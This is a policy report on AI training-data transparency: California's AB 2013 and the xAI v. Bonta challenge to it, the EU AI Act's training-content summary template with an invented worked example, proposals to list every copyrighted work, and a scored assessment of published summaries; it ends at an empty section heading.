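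The main advantage of confidential access is that a regulator or auditor can examine raw text, personal records, licence contracts and filtering code that a developer could not sensibly put on a website. They can also verify the developer's claims by searching the data instead of reading a description of it. But everyone else must then trust the regulator or auditor as well as the developer. If an auditor reports no serious problem, outsiders cannot tell whether it searched carefully or what it would have called serious. Authors learn nothing about their own books, and buyers cannot compare products, unless the regulator or auditor publishes findings.

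A drafter could avoid some of that loss by having the developer publish a broad summary and deposit the detailed inventory with a regulator, while an independent body answers individual queries against it. The author would then get her yes or no without the list being made public. The query service would cost money to run, and it would need limits, because a rival that could submit a million web addresses would soon reconstruct much of the inventory.

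### What developers may reasonably withhold

Californian and federal law both define a trade secret as information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes steps to protect. A developer's training data can plausibly fit that definition. Two companies with similar chips and methods may differ mainly in what data they collected and how they cleaned it, which may have taken each of them years. If rivals can copy good choices for free, fewer companies will pay to make them. In its suit against AB 2013, xAI claimed its data sources, dataset sizes and cleaning methods as trade secrets. According to a news report reposted by SoylentNews, the company argued that if OpenAI learned of an important dataset it lacked, it "would almost certainly acquire that dataset".

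This is a good reason not to publish the filtering code or a complete list of sources with their proportions, but it has little bearing on whether a developer must say that its data includes personal information or that it licensed some of it. Disclosure does less harm when competitors already have the data, as large developers do with much of the public web, or cannot get it, as when the owner of an archive has promised it to one customer. xAI's example applies best to a dataset that is valuable, overlooked and available to anyone who asks. Helping competitors is also not always bad for the public. Shen and colleagues suggest that more openness about exclusive data deals could help newcomers enter the market.

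Security is a narrower reason for developers to withhold information. Google has warned that attackers could plant harmful text where a developer will collect it, and a list of exact websites and upcoming collection dates would help them do this. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that a model learned from "public web pages". The risk falls once collection has ended, but a developer that will return to the same sites for its next model still has reason to withhold the list. Sharing the list with a regulator would help attackers little, provided the regulator stores it securely.

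Publishing a dataset that contains people's addresses, medical histories or private messages would spread material that privacy law protects. This is a strong objection to giving full access or releasing careless samples, but not to stating that the dataset contains such data. Membership queries carry some of this risk. If a model was trained on posts from a forum for people with HIV, a stranger who entered someone's post and received a yes would learn something private. A query service for personal data would therefore have to check that people are asking about themselves.

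Developers also fear handing evidence to people who will sue them, with reason, because American courts are still deciding when training on copyrighted work counts as fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission. A company that believes it acted lawfully could spend years defending itself because a law made it identify possible claimants. This objection applies to named sources, licensing records and membership queries. A broad admission that the data includes copyrighted material gives claimants much less evidence, since copyright covers almost everything people write.

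If disclosure is partly meant to let people enforce their rights, some litigation is the intended result, and fear of it cannot by itself justify withholding information. That fear does affect whether developers comply. Shen and colleagues note that the Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, while Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion. A developer with awkward facts to report may rationally withhold them and risk the smaller sum. Drafters can set a higher penalty, as the EU has done with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or accept less public detail in exchange for fuller reports to a regulator.

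Small firms also object to the amount of work involved. AB 2013 has no size threshold and no general exemption for open-weight models. It covers systems released since 1 January 2022 and applies to anyone who substantially modifies one, including through fine-tuning. Writing a broad description takes little work if the developer kept records from the start. Reconstructing the sources of a four-year-old model after the staff have left could be expensive, and maintaining a query service would be beyond many small teams. An exemption or a simpler form for small developers would meet most of this objection, though a small company can still train on many people's data.

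A model's age complicates the trade-secret question. The data behind a 2022 model is probably worth less to rivals now, so publishing it does less commercial damage. But Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that a developer's legal claim depends partly on whether it could reasonably expect confidentiality when it created the information. A company that built its model before the law existed has a stronger argument on that point. If legislators apply a rule only to future models, they lose some useful information about older ones, but the rule is easier to defend.

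Few of these reasons justify withholding everything, so a rule should require developers to give a reason for each item they withhold. California's SB 53, a separate law on safety disclosures by developers of the most advanced models, lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. A rule based on that provision could also require developers to give the removed text to a regulator. Without such conditions, a developer could withhold everything of substance by using a sentence like the one Anthropic used for 27 different criteria.

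### xAI v. Bonta

xAI (now called SpaceXAI) put the objections to a court on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in federal court. The next day it posted a brief summary of its training data, which it said gave away no trade secrets, and it argued that the law would demand more. In January 2026 it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against the company while the case continued. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes its motion as calling AB 2013 "unconstitutional several times over".

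On 4 March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training data law. xAI had to show, among other things, that it would probably win in the end, and he held that it had not done so on any of its three claims. But he rejected the state's argument that xAI had no right to sue. The state had declined to rule out acting against the company, and xAI had clearly published all it wanted to, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

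The takings claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. The Supreme Court has accepted that trade secrets can be property. Bernal agreed that datasets might qualify in principle, but he found that xAI had written mostly about AI companies in general. xAI acknowledged that many of them use overlapping datasets, and it did not allege that its own were unique, unusually large or distinctively cleaned. OpenAI and Anthropic had also already posted summaries without apparent difficulty, which weakened xAI's case, as Sokhansanj had pointed out in January. If the state accepts such general documents, xAI must explain why it would have to reveal more than those companies did.

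xAI can still improve its case by identifying particular datasets or methods, showing what they are worth, and showing that AB 2013 would force it to reveal them. Until it does, a court cannot easily tell whether xAI has real secrets to protect or just a general preference for privacy.

The speech claim is more complicated and has wider consequences. When a government makes a company publish something, American courts treat this as regulating the company's speech under the First Amendment. They then apply one of several tests, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out from the most to the least demanding:

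- Strict scrutiny requires a compelling state interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. Few laws pass.
- The *Central Hudson* test, named after a 1980 case, covers commercial speech. The interest must be substantial, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, from a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertising, allows required disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, if they reasonably relate to a substantial interest. Most disclosure laws pass.

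xAI asked for strict scrutiny. It argued that AB 2013 dictated the content of its speech and was an indirect attempt to influence what its models say, and it pointed to language about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal replied that this phrase came from the Labor Federation, and that nothing in the statute regulates a model's output. He decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products. A consumer might reasonably want to know, for example, whether a model had trained on certain medical data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his reply to the claim that consumers could make no use of the information: "It strains credulity."

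The judge was inclined to regard the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but he did not apply *Zauderer*. The Supreme Court has mostly used that test against misleading advertising, and he thought this case was too different. Under *Central Hudson*, he concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, which is less than a likelihood. Evidence might still show that broad summaries do little for consumers, or that California asked for more than it needed.

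xAI argued that the statute is vague because it does not define "dataset" or "data point" and its list of topics is open-ended. Bernal observed that the company used the word "dataset" without trouble throughout its own complaint. He also held that a list can give fair warning without being complete. Some questions remain open, including whether the law covers systems that a company licenses from someone else, though xAI had not said that it operated any. Even if the objection to the open-ended list fails as constitutional law, it has some merit as criticism of the drafting, because a developer cannot know when it has disclosed enough.

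xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Twenty-eight scholars and civil-society groups joined a brief on California's side written by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit. S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) summarises their case. They compared the summaries to ingredient lists, asked the court to apply *Zauderer*, and argued that xAI had already complied without apparent harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a separate brief that also asks for relaxed review of accurate commercial information. xAI answered in September that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals.

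Three judges heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that they seemed sceptical of xAI's challenge and mentioned recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate. But according to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Judges' questions at a hearing do not reliably predict a ruling, and the court had not published one by 28 November.

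The climate decision, issued nine days before the hearing, is a better guide to how the court might reason. As Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains, the court left in force a duty to report emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys. The court treated those figures as commercial speech and applied the intermediate test. It blocked, for now, duties to report emissions along the supply chain and to assess climate-related financial risk. Most of AB 2013 resembles the duty left in force, because it concerns facts about the developer's own work. A future law requiring developers to report how each data vendor treated its workers might look more like the duties the court blocked.

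Bernal decided only that xAI had not justified temporary protection from AB 2013, not whether the law is constitutional, and the appeal is about that same decision. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with him, the law stays in force and the district court, which has paused the case during the appeal, returns to the underlying claims. If it disagrees, it could stop the state from enforcing the law against xAI while the case continues. For now, developers have to publish their summaries.

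The reasoning in the appeal could matter more than the result. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for strict scrutiny would also threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Lawyers and campaigners supporting California told the publication they thought this unlikely, though they are not neutral. In a March 2026 brief to the Supreme Court in another case, xAI (2026) also argued that compelled speech typically triggers strict scrutiny and that the Ninth Circuit's approach has no limiting principle.

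Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements, to tie those facts to the product, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. The Ninth Circuit has blocked California laws that made online companies report on hate speech and misinformation, or on the risk of children seeing harmful content. A requirement to state how much of the training text is in each language would be easier to defend than one to assess whether the data is biased. Researchers could use the figures to assess bias themselves.

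Under the intermediate test, the specification gap is also a legal problem. A summary too vague to inform anyone does not directly advance the state's interest. A very detailed one is open to the objection that the state asked for more than it needed, and it strengthens the trade-secret claim. How much detail is necessary depends on the purpose the state gives. California defends AB 2013 largely as a way to help people compare AI systems, and it would be hard to justify the book-by-book detail that an author needs for that purpose alone.

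## Writing a public summary of training data

The EU and California wrote their disclosure rules for different readers. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many tasks and that other companies can build into their products) to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest enforce their rights. California defends AB 2013 mainly as a way to help customers compare AI systems, and Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) gives the same aim. A developer that offers its model in both places must publish both documents but can write them from one set of records.

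### Keeping the records

The developer starts with an inventory of datasets, which should state what each dataset is, who compiled it, where and when the developer obtained it, and at which stage of training it was used, with one row per dataset. The EU summary covers every stage from pretraining onwards, so the inventory has to include human ratings and examples generated by other models as well as web pages. The summary doesn't cover documents that a finished chatbot looks up while answering a question, unless the model also learns from them.

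Each row also needs a legal basis. For a licensed archive, that is the contract. For scraped pages, a developer in Europe can rely on the copyright exception for text and data mining. This lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the owner has reserved the right, for example through a machine-readable notice (Kochetkov, 2026, *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*). The developer should record how it checked for such notices. American developers mostly claim fair use instead. Neither disclosure law requires the developer to publish a legal basis for each dataset, but both require separate information about licensed data, so the developer needs to know which datasets are licensed.

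The EU asks developers to report the size of their data after filtering and other processing but before training. This leaves some room for interpretation, because a developer may train on only part of the pool it prepared, as Olmo 3's developer did. If a developer prepared a pool of 11 trillion tokens and used a training mix of 9 trillion, the two figures would fall in different EU size bands. The developer should keep both figures and state which one it reported.

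For each filter, the developer notes what the filter removed, how much and why. Some of this is impossible to reconstruct later, as the Apertus team found when it tried to check image collections for opt-outs. EU rules excuse lost records only for models put on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Providers of these models may leave gaps where the information is unavailable or disproportionately hard to retrieve, but they must state and justify them.

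### The EU template, field by field

Providers have to use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (24 July 2025). The form has three parts: general information, data sources and processing.

In the general information section, the developer gives its name, the exact version of the model, the date the model reached the EU market and any existing model the developer modified to make it. The developer then ticks a size band for each type of training data.

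| Type of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

The developer also describes the kinds of content, such as fiction, scientific text or source code, and the languages, especially the EU's official ones. It gives the month it last collected data.

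The data-sources part begins with public datasets, which are collections that someone else compiled and anyone can download for free, including snapshots of Common Crawl. The developer must name and link to each "large" one. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used, so at most 33 datasets of any one type can qualify. The developer only has to give a general description of the rest. For example, if a developer used 5 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 150 billion tokens, and the developer would not have to name English-language Wikipedia, which came to 3 billion tokens in GPT-3's training data.

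A developer that licenses data commercially from rightsholders states only that it has such licences and whether they cover text, images or something else. The European Commission reasons that the rightsholders are parties to the contracts and so already know about the use of their data. A newspaper that licensed its archive would know, but the freelancers who wrote for it may not. The developer names private datasets from other sources, such as data brokers, only if the datasets are publicly known. Otherwise it describes their content in general terms, including whether they contain personal data or copyrighted work.

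Scraped data requires the most detail. The developer names its crawlers, the programs that visit and copy web pages, and explains their purpose and behaviour. This includes whether they respect paywalls and robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website's owner wants crawlers to avoid. The developer also gives the months of collection and describes the kinds of sites it scraped. It lists the top 10% of the internet domains whose content it used, ranked by how much it scraped from each. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

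The domain list covers only pages that the developer scraped or paid someone to scrape. Most developers start with Common Crawl, and a developer that takes its web text from there reports it as a public dataset and lists no domains.

The developer states whether it trained on users' conversations with its AI models and whether it trained on user data from its other services, such as email or social media, and it describes the services involved. For synthetic data, which is material an AI model generated for training, the developer names any general-purpose model on the market that it used and describes any others, including its own unreleased models. The last heading covers all other data, including books the developer scanned itself and answers and ratings it bought from human workers. The developer does not have to report who those workers were or what it paid them.

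In the processing part, the developer describes how it respected rightsholders' reservations and how it removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material. The instructions exclude data choices made to improve the model's abilities, so the developer doesn't have to mention a quality filter like Apertus's, even though such a filter strongly affects what the model learns from.

The developer must publish the summary on its website, and wherever else it distributes the model, by the day the model reaches the EU market. This duty, which also covers open-source models, began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when it began. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these developers, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, fines can reach 3% of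 worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may check whether a developer filled in the form correctly but will not investigate whether the developer used a particular work.

### California's twelve items

California's AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" that includes twelve items but provides no form for it, according to the text in AGORA's online collection of AI laws (*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024). The EU template has direct equivalents for only some of these items.

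| AB 2013 item | Nearest field in the EU template |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets and well-known private ones; the largest scraped domains |
| 2. How the datasets further the system's purpose | None |
| 3. Number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers | One of three fixed bands for each type of data |
| 4. Types of data points, or of labels | Kinds of content; nothing on labels |
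| 5. Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain | Required only for private datasets that the developer does not name |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Whether it has commercial licences or obtained other private datasets |
| 7. Whether they include personal information | Required for unnamed private datasets; separate questions on user data |
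| 8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of customers | None |
| 9. Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | Only steps to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content |
| 10. When the data was collected, and whether collection continues | Period for scraped data; latest date for everything |
| 11. When the developer first used the datasets | None |
| 12. Whether it used synthetic data | The same, plus the models that generated it |

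California's list covers the contents of the data and the developer's reasons for choosing it better than the EU template does. A developer that filters its data for quality would have to say so under item 9. The statute also defines training to include testing and validation, so a developer should describe the data it used to check the model. The EU template covers only data the model learned from.

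The European summary gives more detail about where the data came from. California does not require developers to disclose the names of crawlers, a list of domains, the languages in the data, how they treat opt-outs or how they remove illegal content, and it has no separate question about users' conversations. The differences roughly follow the two laws' aims, since a rightsholder needs a crawler's name more than a consumer does. But a consumer in California who wants a model that works well in Portuguese would find the European summary more useful, because it covers languages.

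### A worked example

Suppose a large company trained a chatbot on 12 trillion tokens of filtered text, all scraped by its own crawler from 2 million domains. It then adjusted the model with a much smaller amount of other data. The company and its answers are invented, but the fields come from the EU template.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Size | Text: more than 10 trillion tokens |
| Kinds of content | News, reference works, forums, blogs, source code |
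| Latest collection | March 2026 |
| Languages | Mostly English; some text in all 24 official EU languages |
| Public datasets | None |
| Licensed and other private data | None |
| Scraped data | ExampleBot collected text for training from January 2025 to March 2026. It obeys robots.txt and stays out of paywalled pages. A downloadable file lists 200,000 domains. |
| User data | Yes: conversations with the company's earlier chatbot |
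| Synthetic data | Yes: example answers from another company's model, with a link to that model's summary |
| Other sources | Ratings of answers by paid workers |
| Opt-outs | The crawler checked robots.txt at each visit |
| Illegal content | Software compared pages with lists of known illegal sites |

The company lists 200,000 domains, which is 10% of its 2 million. A small firm with the same data would list only 1,000, or one domain in 2,000, because it lists 5% of its domains (here 100,000) or 1,000, whichever is lower. The 1,000 limit applies to any small firm that has used more than 20,000 domains, which is not many for a model trained on web text.

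Suppose someone runs a website about lighthouses with 30,000 tokens of text, about one part in 400 million of the total. She downloads the company's file and does not find her site. The file leaves out 1.8 million of the domains the company used, so she cannot tell whether the company used hers. If the developer were a small firm, the file would leave out 1,999,000.

She can still search her server's records for visits by ExampleBot between the dates given in the summary, if she kept those records and the crawler identified itself accurately. A visit would not prove that her text reached the model, because a filter may have removed it. She can also see whether the company obeys the kind of opt-out she uses, and ask it whether it used material from her domain. The European Commission recommends that providers answer such questions from rightsholders, but answering is voluntary.

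The owner of a listed site learns that the company used something from it, but not which pages. Because the list gives only domain names such as "example.com", a blogger on a shared platform may find the platform listed but not learn whether the company used her blog.

In California, the company could describe its source as publicly available websites, say when it collected the data, give a range for the number of data points, and state that the data includes copyrighted works and personal information. The lighthouse enthusiast would then have no crawler to look for or list to search.

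If the company had instead used Common Crawl snapshots containing the same pages, its EU summary would have been much shorter, but she might have learned more from it. Common Crawl publishes an index of the web addresses in each snapshot, so she could have looked up her site and found out whether the company had started with a copy of her pages. She still couldn't have found out whether the company's filters had kept them.

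### Choices that make a summary useful

A developer can comply with either law by giving a range, but a single range can cover datasets of very different sizes. GPT-3, trained on 300 billion tokens, and Olmo 3, trained on a mix of 5.9 trillion, would fall in the same band on the EU template. The top band has no upper limit, so the invented company could use 40 trillion tokens for its next model and report the same size. A rounded total would show that growth while revealing little to rivals. The proportions of each source would reveal more, and the template does not require them, so a reader who learns that the company used customers' conversations cannot tell whether they made up a thousandth of the data or half.

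Names are more useful than categories because a reader can look up a named dataset, as Common Crawl's index allowed in the example. AB 2013's first item, "sources or owners", seems to call for names, but the statute does not define how much detail a high-level summary needs. The law firm Goodwin's guide, *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), found that OpenAI and Anthropic had both answered with categories, such as publicly available information and data from partners. Goodwin expected other developers to do the same. A company that has already named its large public datasets in a European summary cannot keep them secret by leaving them out of its Californian one.

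Many developers build on another developer's model and usually cannot fully describe the data behind it. Under EU rules, a company that modifies a model enough to become the provider of a new one reports only the data it added. It must name the original model and link to its summary where one is available. The company therefore doesn't have to guess what the original was trained on, but readers have to follow the links, and the original may have no summary. Its developer may have until August 2027 to publish one, or may never have offered the model in Europe. Researchers traced Olmo 3's ancestry and found chains up to eight steps long, any of which could include a model without a summary.

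California's law also applies to companies that substantially modify a model. It refers in one place to data "used by the developer" and in another to datasets used in the system's development. The first phrase suggests that a company has to describe only the data it added, while the second could include the original training data. A careful company would describe its own data, name the original model and state what it does not know about that model's training data.

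The laws also differ on when a developer must revise its summary. In the EU, a developer that trains further on data that makes the old summary out of date must update it at six-month intervals, or sooner if the change is "materially significant", a phrase the Commission does not define. An update to cover a few more weeks of the same kind of news could probably wait for the next interval, but a developer that starts training on customers' private messages should update its summary sooner. In California, a developer must post the documentation before releasing a new version or other update that materially changes how the system works or performs. A company that improved its chatbot without new data might therefore have to revisit its Californian page but not its European one. A dated version history, which the EU template includes, lets readers see what changed.

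### Proposals to list every work

The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a resolution of 10 March, goes much further than the template. Its preamble calls for "an itemised list identifying each item of copyright-protected content used for training". The Parliament wants the duty to cover companies that deploy AI systems as well as those that develop models, and to include content that a system retrieves while answering questions. It suggests that the EU's Intellectual Property Office act as an intermediary that notifies rightsholders when a developer has used their work and has the power to check whether developers have disclosed everything.

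Its proposed penalty for incomplete disclosure could matter more than the list. A court would presume that a developer had used a work unless the developer proved otherwise, and a developer that lost would pay the rightsholder's reasonable legal costs. At present, a writer has to prove that a developer used her book, even though the developer holds the evidence. Under the presumption, a developer with poor records would have trouble proving that it hadn't used the book.

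The resolution is not law, and its operative paragraphs are more cautious than its preamble. In them, the resolution asks the Commission to propose documentation of copyrighted sources and to keep improving the template, but it does not repeat the phrase about an itemised list. The preamble also states that information about third-party content is not a trade secret, which developers dispute. A later paragraph on crawling records, however, asks the Commission to take trade secrets into account.

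The European Commission has since replied in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*. It defended the template as a clear and uniform framework and pointed again to the voluntary answers to rightsholders that it recommends. It promised to monitor how the template works and to "explore the need for complementary mechanisms" to help rightsholders obtain information. The passage on transparency addresses neither the itemised list nor the presumption. Elsewhere the Commission said it would investigate ways to strengthen rightsholders' position in enforcement, which could include something like the presumption, though it did not promise one.

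In the United States, according to Kochetkov, Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would require developers to publish a Training Data Use Record. A second record, updated monthly, would cover data that systems use while running. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce both requirements. Mondaq's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, warns that many organisations do not keep such detailed documentation and that opponents in court could demand it if they did. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the senator's office, lists a subpoena for copyright holders among the measures to protect creators but mentions neither record, so the records may not be central to the plan.

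That subpoena resembles the one in the TRAIN Act, a separate bipartisan bill. Senator Welch's office, in *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025), explains that a copyright owner could ask a federal court to order a developer to hand over training records that identify her work, if she believed in good faith that the developer had used it. According to AGORA, a developer that failed to comply would face a rebuttable presumption against it. A public summary that listed domains would give an author grounds for her belief if the list included a website that carries her work.

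A third proposal, the CLEAR Act, would require developers to file a notice for each work, and the Copyright Office would publish the notices in a database. The U.S. Senate's *CLEAR Act Text* (2026) limits this requirement to works registered with the Copyright Office, with an equivalent for certain old sound recordings. Developers could check their data against the catalogue of registered works, but it leaves out most blog posts, photographs and forum comments, since few people register them.

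None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Giella (2026) reported on 26 November, in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, that the TRAIN Act was still a proposal and Blackburn's text still a discussion draft. Bills not passed by early January lapse with the current Congress. The White House believes that training on copyrighted material is lawful and wants Congress to leave the question to the courts. The TRAIN Act's subpoena could coexist with that position, but Blackburn's draft directly contradicts it because it also declares that unauthorised training is not fair use.

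The British government has not decided whether to require disclosure of the copyrighted works used to train AI. More than 10,000 people signed Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, a petition for a legal duty to disclose these works in enough detail for creators to identify their own. In its response of 27 August 2026, the government agreed that more transparency can help rightsholders and said it was working on best practice. It is considering a statutory duty among other options, but says any requirement would have to be useful, workable and proportionate.

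### The case for and against itemisation

Most creators want to know whether developers used their work, which they can learn only from information about individual works. Kochetkov cites a survey for the British government in which 22% of artists reported that developers had used their work to train AI, while 63% were unsure. The Parliament adds that a licensing market depends on transparency, since owners can hardly negotiate a price for a use they do not know about. A list of works would also be easier to test than a broad description. An outsider could show that the list was wrong by finding a book that was used but not listed, whereas almost no evidence could disprove the statement that a developer used "publicly available data".

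The most common objection is the amount of work. Finnegan, a law firm commenting on an earlier American bill, reported the concern that developers would have to name millions of works and that the resulting public database might be inconsistent and hard to search. Size alone is a weaker objection than it sounds. If the invented company's pages average 1,000 tokens, it has 12 billion pages. Their addresses would take up roughly one terabyte, compared with nearly 50 terabytes for the text, and the company's crawler already recorded the addresses.

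Turning those addresses into a list of works is much harder. One page may contain an article, a photograph and a quoted poem, each with a different owner. A pirated novel may not include its title. European copyright arises without registration, so there is no complete catalogue to check the pages against. An itemised list in the Parliament's sense would therefore contain many errors and omissions even if the developer were honest. Under the proposed presumption, the omissions could make the developer liable for works it had never used.

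Other critics doubt that the information would be very useful. AGG's *Knowing Is (Only) Half the Battle*, another law firm's analysis, points out that a subpoena can show that a model was trained on a work, but not that anyone infringed its copyright. That is a limitation in the United States, where courts have not settled whether training is fair use, but it matters less in the EU. If a copyright owner there reserved her rights properly and then finds that a commercial developer trained on her work without a licence, she has much of what she needs for a claim.

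Chen, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, expects the TRAIN Act to increase record-keeping costs and push developers towards licensed data, which many creators want. But the largest developers can best afford licences, and they may prefer to deal with large publishers. In a report Kochetkov quotes, the US Copyright Office predicted that smaller copyright owners would miss out on licensing deals or get poor terms.

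Kochetkov proposes that developers record each work, the legal basis for using it and the date they ingested it, without publishing the list. A qualified auditor would inspect the list and report to the regulator, and the public would still get only aggregate information. This would protect trade secrets and make false summaries riskier for developers. But an author would still need some way to ask about her own work, such as the TRAIN Act's subpoena or a query service.

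The EU could give website owners a direct answer with very little extra work. A developer has to rank all its domains to find the top 10%, so it already has the complete list. For the invented company, that list would be a file of about 40 megabytes. The cut-off saves hardly any work, even for the small firms it is meant to spare, and mainly keeps the remaining sources confidential. Making the voluntary answers compulsory would give the owner of the lighthouse site a yes or a no and preserve most of that confidentiality.

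A novelist whose book appeared on someone else's website would need to search by the text itself. The European Commission is finishing a study of a registry in which rightsholders could record their opt-outs using digital fingerprints, short codes computed from a work's content that let software recognise copies. If developers had to check their training data against such a registry, they could also report which works matched, without anyone compiling a list by hand.

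## Judging the summaries that have been published

The European Commission's template comes with instructions for filling it in but none for assessing the completed summaries. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed a scoring system and tested it on the five summaries they could find in January 2026. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla, which funded the study. All three want the EU to enforce its disclosure rules, so they are not neutral, but they published every question and its weight, which lets anyone recalculate the scores.

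### How the grading works

The researchers broke the template down into 242 questions. For example, the field for the developer's name and contact details becomes four questions, including whether the contact details are more specific than the company's general address. Each question belongs to one of six quality dimensions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score. Accessibility (whether readers can find and open the information) and comprehension (whether they can understand it) make up a usefulness score.

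The evaluator scores each answer 1 if sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if not, then multiplies the score by a weight from 1 to 25. Giving a date in the right format has a weight of 1, while each of the four questions about the list of scraped domains has a weight of 25. The evaluator leaves out questions that do not apply, so a developer that used no synthetic data does not lose points for not naming the models used to generate such data.

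AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), a later grading of an OpenAI summary, shows how the weights work. Under the published weights, OpenAI earned 280 of the 383 transparency points available for the section on scraped data, or 73%. It lost 50 points for listing no domains, and a complete list would have raised its score to 86%. It also lost 50 of the section's 83 usefulness points for this omission, and scored 24% on usefulness. The usefulness score is therefore more relevant to a website owner who wants to know whether OpenAI scraped her site, because a developer can omit the list of domains she needs and still score fairly well on transparency.

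Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall score as the average of the section scores, but the published figures do not match. Apertus, the Swiss model, has an overall transparency score of 92.90%, whereas its eight section scores average 95.21%. The likely explanation is that the overall score was calculated as AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* describes, by dividing all the points a developer earned by the points available, which gives more weight to sections with more points. Using the plain average would not change the order of the five documents, but it would raise the transparency letter grade of three of them.

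The weights are the researchers' own judgement of what matters. One evaluator scored each document, then reviewed the scores with a second. They recorded no disagreements, but this kind of review is a weaker check than having two people score independently, as the Stanford index did. The graders assumed a statement was correct unless something else in the summary contradicted it, so a high mark for correctness does not mean that anyone compared the answers with the training data, which requires different methods.

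### Apertus and Phi-4 compared

Apertus scored highest of the five, and a document about Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest. A dash means that no question of that kind applied.

| Part of the document | Transparency: Apertus | Transparency: Phi-4 | Usefulness: Apertus | Usefulness: Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The document itself | 87.04% | 87.04% | 84.21% | 81.58% |
| General information | 74.62% | 70.59% | 93.75% | 100% |
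| Public datasets | 100% | 3.70% | 100% | 0% |
| Private datasets | 100% | 53.85% | – | – |
| Scraped data | 100% | 0% | – | 0% |
| User data | 100% | 0% | – | – |
| Synthetic and other data | 100% | 8.89% | – | 0% |
| Processing | 100% | 52.00% | 100% | 0% |
| Overall | 92.90% | 33.30% | 97.14% | 24.54% |

The two documents scored about the same for presentation and general information but differed in their information about the data. The Apertus team filled in every field and stated where a section did not apply. Microsoft left out the section on user data. Asked whether it had trained on public data, it wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which does not answer the question and is what any company would say.

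However, Microsoft had not labelled this document as an EU summary. Blankvoort and colleagues found it under the title "Data Summary" among the model's files on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They graded it because its structure resembled the template and readers might take it for the official summary. Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, so its summary was probably not due until August 2027. The score of 33.30% is good evidence that the document tells readers little, but not that Microsoft broke the law.

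High marks can also mislead. Bria AI, which makes image generators, reported that it had trained only on licensed data and scored 100% for transparency on every kind of data source. But the template requires almost no detail about licensed data, so a photographer could read the summary and not learn whose pictures Bria had used. Hugging Face named the models that generated the synthetic data for SmolLM3, but it put the names in the wrong field of its summary, so it scored zero for usefulness on that section. The grades show how well a developer filled in the template, but how much a reader learns also depends on what the template requires.

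### Who has published since January 2026

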